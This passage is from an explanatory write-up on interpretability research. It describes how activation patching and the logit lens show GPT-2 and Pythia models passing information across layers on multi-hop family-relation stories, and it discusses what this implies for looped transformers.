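with negative values set to zero. If D is 4 in the original story, −2 in the changed story and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6 = 0.5. High recovery at the changed word means that the other positions haven't yet taken in its meaning, or that the last position reads it directly from there. High recovery at the last position means that the information has arrived. The layers in between are where the model passes it along and combines it.

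In models without further training, information generally left the changed word at earlier layers when the story was longer. In stories made up only of siblings, it also tended to reach the last position earlier, but this second result disappeared in stories with more varied relations. So these models may handle longer chains partly by starting sooner. A looped model that did the same within its first loop could follow a longer chain without extra loops.

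Finetuning on the task made the effect clearer. Curth and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either making small changes to the attention layers alone or updating all the weights. Patching showed that models finetuned either way spread the work over more layers for longer chains, starting earlier and finishing later. The logit lens showed the answer appearing later on longer chains only in the models with all weights updated.

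Full retraining harmed general language ability the most. GPT-2 Large's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 15.6 to more than 1,000, compared with 15.7 after the lighter training. The fully retrained models also did worse on stories with 11 to 15 hops, while the lightly trained ones kept their accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses its full depth on the chains it trained on has no layers left for longer ones. A looped model could add loops for those longer chains.

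The stories don't isolate hops completely. Each hop adds a sentence, so stories with more hops are also longer. Adding a brother or sister to the chain usually leaves the answer unchanged, so a ten-hop story with many siblings may need far fewer than ten steps. The patching tests, which used about 30 stories per setting, also included cases in which the model's original answer was wrong.

Despite these weaknesses, the study is more likely to detect an effect than the depth score, because it measures a single answer token, while Csordás and colleagues averaged over the tokens of whole answers. Curth and colleagues suspect that such averaging, along with loosely defined difficulty, also explains another negative result, by Hu, Zhou and Zhang. In both studies, training matters a great deal and any adaptation in large pretrained models is limited.

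A study of looped models should include an ordinary transformer with the same total number of layers, trained on the same questions. If answers to questions with more hops also appear in later layers of that transformer, a similar rise in the depth a looped model needs is not specific to looping. The study would still need to test whether the halting rule runs more iterations as the needed depth rises.
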